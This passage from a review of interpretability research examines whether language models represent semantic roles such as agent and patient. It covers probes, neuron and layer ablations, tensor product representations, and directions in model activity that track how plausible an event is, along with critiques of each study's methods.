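Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used both methods to find out whether role information comes from word prediction or from later training. They trained four networks, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters excluding word vectors, on about 103 million words and word pieces from Wikipedia. In the test, the model marks the part of a sentence that answers a question about it, such as "Who took a walk?" for "The dog took a long walk in the park". The F1 score measures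 the overlap between the marked words and the right ones.

In the frozen networks below, only the word vectors and a small answering layer could change after training on Wikipedia. The figures are averages over five runs.

| F1, in percent | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Trained on Wikipedia, then frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
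| Trained on Wikipedia, then on the questions | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

Learning to predict words added 12 to 19 points over random weights. Part of this gain depends on the word vectors, which could still adapt to the questions. When the researchers also froze those, except for the marker that separates question from sentence, the gain shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger networks and disappeared in the two smaller ones. The sentences are also ordinary prose, and a reader can tell without grammar that the dog took the walk, not the park. The scores are therefore some evidence that word prediction teaches roles, but little evidence about cases like the tiger and the panther.

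For the ablations, Griffiths and Musolesi looked for neurons whose activity varied with a particular role, switched them off and measured the model's score on questions about that role. They repeated the test on GPT-2 and on Pythia, the model series Michaelov and colleagues had used.

| Model | Change in agent score without "agent neurons" | Change in time score without "time neurons" |
|---|---|---|
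| Own network, 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Own network, 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Own network, 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Own network, 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 | not reported |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 | not reported |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Griffiths and Musolesi interpret the first column as a reorganization, in which small models need their agent neurons but the same kind of neuron hurts performance in larger ones. The figures for their own networks come from single runs with very low scores, and the 14.4-point jump starts from a score of about 10. The GPT-2 and Pythia results are more trustworthy because they come from five runs each, and switching off random neurons made almost no difference. In both families, the effect of agent neurons fades to about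 zero as the models grow, but does not reverse.

The fading could mean that larger networks spread the agent role over more neurons, so that no small group is essential. The researchers' layer counts only partly support this. They switched off whole layers one at a time and counted how many were needed to account for 80% of the total effect on the agent score. The number rose from about 2 of 4 layers in the smallest network to 21 of 48 in the larger GPT-2, but the share fell from 58% to 44%.

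In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) studied eight roles other than agent, including instruments and locations. One of their pairs begins "The courier delivered the package". The model should predict a destination such as "office" after "to the" and an instrument such as "truck" after "with the". This comes close to testing whether the model can produce a role filler that fits. The method estimates how much each component contributes to predicting the right word when the role changes, which takes less computation than switching off each component in turn.

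Aljaafari and colleagues found that in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 20 components accounted for about 90% of the estimated contribution for each of the four roles they report in detail, and the components were largely different for different roles. Some of this concentration comes from the method, which keeps only the 200 strongest connections, and these join just 31 to 36 components. The components might also be tracking the words "to" and "with" rather than the roles, but the results hardly changed when the researchers reworded the sentences to check this for instruments and locations.

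They also followed the components through training and concluded that a set can be in place before the model relies on it, but their timings show the opposite order. By their measures, the model depended on the instrument components from step 32 of about 143,000, and the set settled at step 128. The components for time show the same order. After 32 steps a model has barely begun to learn which words are common, so this early dependence probably has little to do with instruments. Better support for their conclusion comes from a measure of how much of the model's performance the components can reproduce. This measure rose and fell sharply during training, while the set itself changed smoothly.

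### Attaching nouns to roles

A model that represents "The cop arrested the crook" must record the cop, the crook and which of them did the arresting. Older sentence models added up the word vectors, which loses who arrested whom.

A tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, gives each role a vector as well. It multiplies every number in the noun's vector by every number in the role's vector and adds up the resulting grids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cop" is (2, 1), "crook" is (1, 3), the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1). The agent's numbers then end up in the first column and the patient's in the second:

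- The cop arrested the crook: first column (2, 1), second column (1, 3)
- The crook arrested the cop: first column (1, 3), second column (2, 1)

Multiplying the grid by the agent's role vector gives the noun that is the agent. In a real network, the role vectors may not give each role its own column, but the same calculation can still recover the noun.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary language models learn something like this without being designed to. They built vectors by Smolensky's recipe, adjusted them to match a model's activity as closely as possible, and put them in place of the real activity. The behaviour of the models, including seven large ones, changed little. The recipe also allows precise edits. When a model read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers edited the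 vectors so that "clever" described the object instead of the subject, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the edit changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied the idea to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subjects and objects drawn from 77 occupations. Each of three models read one of these sentences and then completed a passive one, such as "the student will be seen by the". Changing the noun attached to the subject role changed the answer almost exactly as much as copying in the activity from a sentence about someone else (the effects correlated above .999 in all three models). The models could not have relied on plausibility to answer, because a linguist, for example,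 is about as likely to see a student as an actor is.

Both studies define roles by grammatical position, though. In "the actor will see the chef", the subject is also the one who sees, so the test cannot distinguish subjects from agents. A sentence like "The butter melted", where the subject is the thing affected, would distinguish the two.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) did separate position from role. Its sentences pair a doctor with a nurse, a teacher with a student, or a driver with a passenger, and use active, passive and other constructions so that each noun appears early and late, as agent and as patient. A probe of the model's activity at the end of the sentence identified a noun's role correctly 98% to 99% of the time in three models with 12 or 27 billion parameters, far above what Denning and colleagues found. These models are newer and mostly larger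 than theirs, and the probe had an easier task, naming one noun's role instead of comparing two sentences.

The high scores apply only to pairs of nouns that the probe had trained on. When it trained on two pairs and was tested on the third, it was 59% to 64% accurate using the activity at the noun itself. At the end of the sentence it scored well below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to their test set-up. The probe may have learned how the model represents a doctor as the agent rather than how it represents agents in general. Three pairs of nouns are very few to learn a general role from. McCoy and colleagues found that their recipe extends to new combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject when the word had occurred only in other positions, but the noun itself was not new.

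Their ablation illustrates the opposite danger, that a probe can miss something that matters. Another method picks out a small part of a model's activity that researchers can translate into words. Probes identified roles from this part with only 57% to 59% accuracy, slightly worse than from a random part of the same size. Yet in Gemma 3 27B, erasing the ten most active directions in it at the noun cut the model's accuracy on questions like "Who treated someone?" from 99% to 74%. Accuracy on a question about which person had a given profession stayed at 92%, and erasing a random part of the same size did almost no damage. The same ablation had no effect specific to roles in Qwen3.6 27B. In Gemma 3 12B it damaged both kinds of answer, so the researchers could not interpret the result.

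### A direction for how likely an event is

Thematic fit requires a model to assign roles correctly and also to know, for example, that cops are more likely to do the arresting. Kauf and colleagues used probes and found early signs that models represent how plausible an event is. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Is This Just Fantasy?* and looked for a direction in a model's activity that separates probable events from improbable ones.

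Researchers looked for a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to how probable an event is. They used pairs of phrases by Hu and colleagues, such as baking a cake inside an oven and inside an airfryer. For each pair, they took the model's activity at the full stop and subtracted the improbable sentence's numbers from the probable one's. Then they averaged the differences over all pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activity is (5, 2) for the oven and (3, 3) for the airfryer, a difference of (2, −1). For chilling a drink, it is (4, 4) with ice and (3, 3) with snow, a difference of (1, 1). The average, (1.5, 0), is the direction. Its second number is zero because that part of the activity did not vary consistently with probability.

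A new sentence's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the direction. If the direction is (1.5, 0), and cutting bread with a knife gives (4, 1) while cutting it with a ruler gives (2, 5), the scores are 6 and 3, so the knife sentence is rated more plausible. Lepori and colleagues found a separate direction for each pair of categories, including impossible and inconceivable events, and tested the directions on three other collections of sentences.

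In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did as well as sentence probabilities or better on every distinction. The largest gain, and the most relevant to the dispute over impossible events, came on items like the parking ticket from the brake, where a related word skews sentence probabilities. On these items the direction reliably identified the possible event, such as research funded by a traveler rather than research funded by a microscope. These models therefore distinguish the two events internally, although their probabilities obscure it. In smaller models the directions were less reliable and sometimes did worse than probabilities.

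The comparison slightly favours the directions, because the researchers built them from labelled examples, whereas computing a sentence's probability requires no labels. But the labels came from different sentences about different events than those tested, so memorised labels cannot explain the directions' results.

To see how well this matches people's answers, Lepori and colleagues placed each sentence along three directions and fitted a simple statistical model to predict what share of people would put it in each category. Its predictions were closer to people's answers than those of a version that used sentence probability. The table shows its predictions for Gemma 2 9B beside the share of adults who called the event possible. Each sentence begins "Someone is about to".

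| Event | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | .99 | .70 | 1.00 |
| clean a road | .94 | .62 | .97 |
| clean a cloud | .09 | .57 | .05 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | .94 | .59 | 1.00 |
| stay awake for 5 days | .67 | .63 | .53 |
| stay awake for 5 years | .25 | .60 | .05 |

Sentence probability hardly separates hours from years, while positions along the directions fall as people's judgments do and are near the middle where people disagree. Position along the direction for probable and improbable events correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely the events are, and much less with ratings of other qualities, such as grammar or emotion. Position along the direction between impossible and inconceivable events correlated with how easily people could picture the sentence, which fits Hu and colleagues' idea that people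 cannot imagine inconceivable events, such as baking a cake inside a sigh.

All of these patterns could be by-products that the models don't use, so Lepori and colleagues also ran a first causal test. They added a multiple of a direction to the activity of two models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, while the models were writing. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". When pushed towards impossible events, it produced "video game" and "snake". The less likely the category they pushed towards, the lower the probability that the same model, without the push, assigned to the text. However, they compared the push only with no push, and a push of the same size in a random direction might also have made the text stranger.
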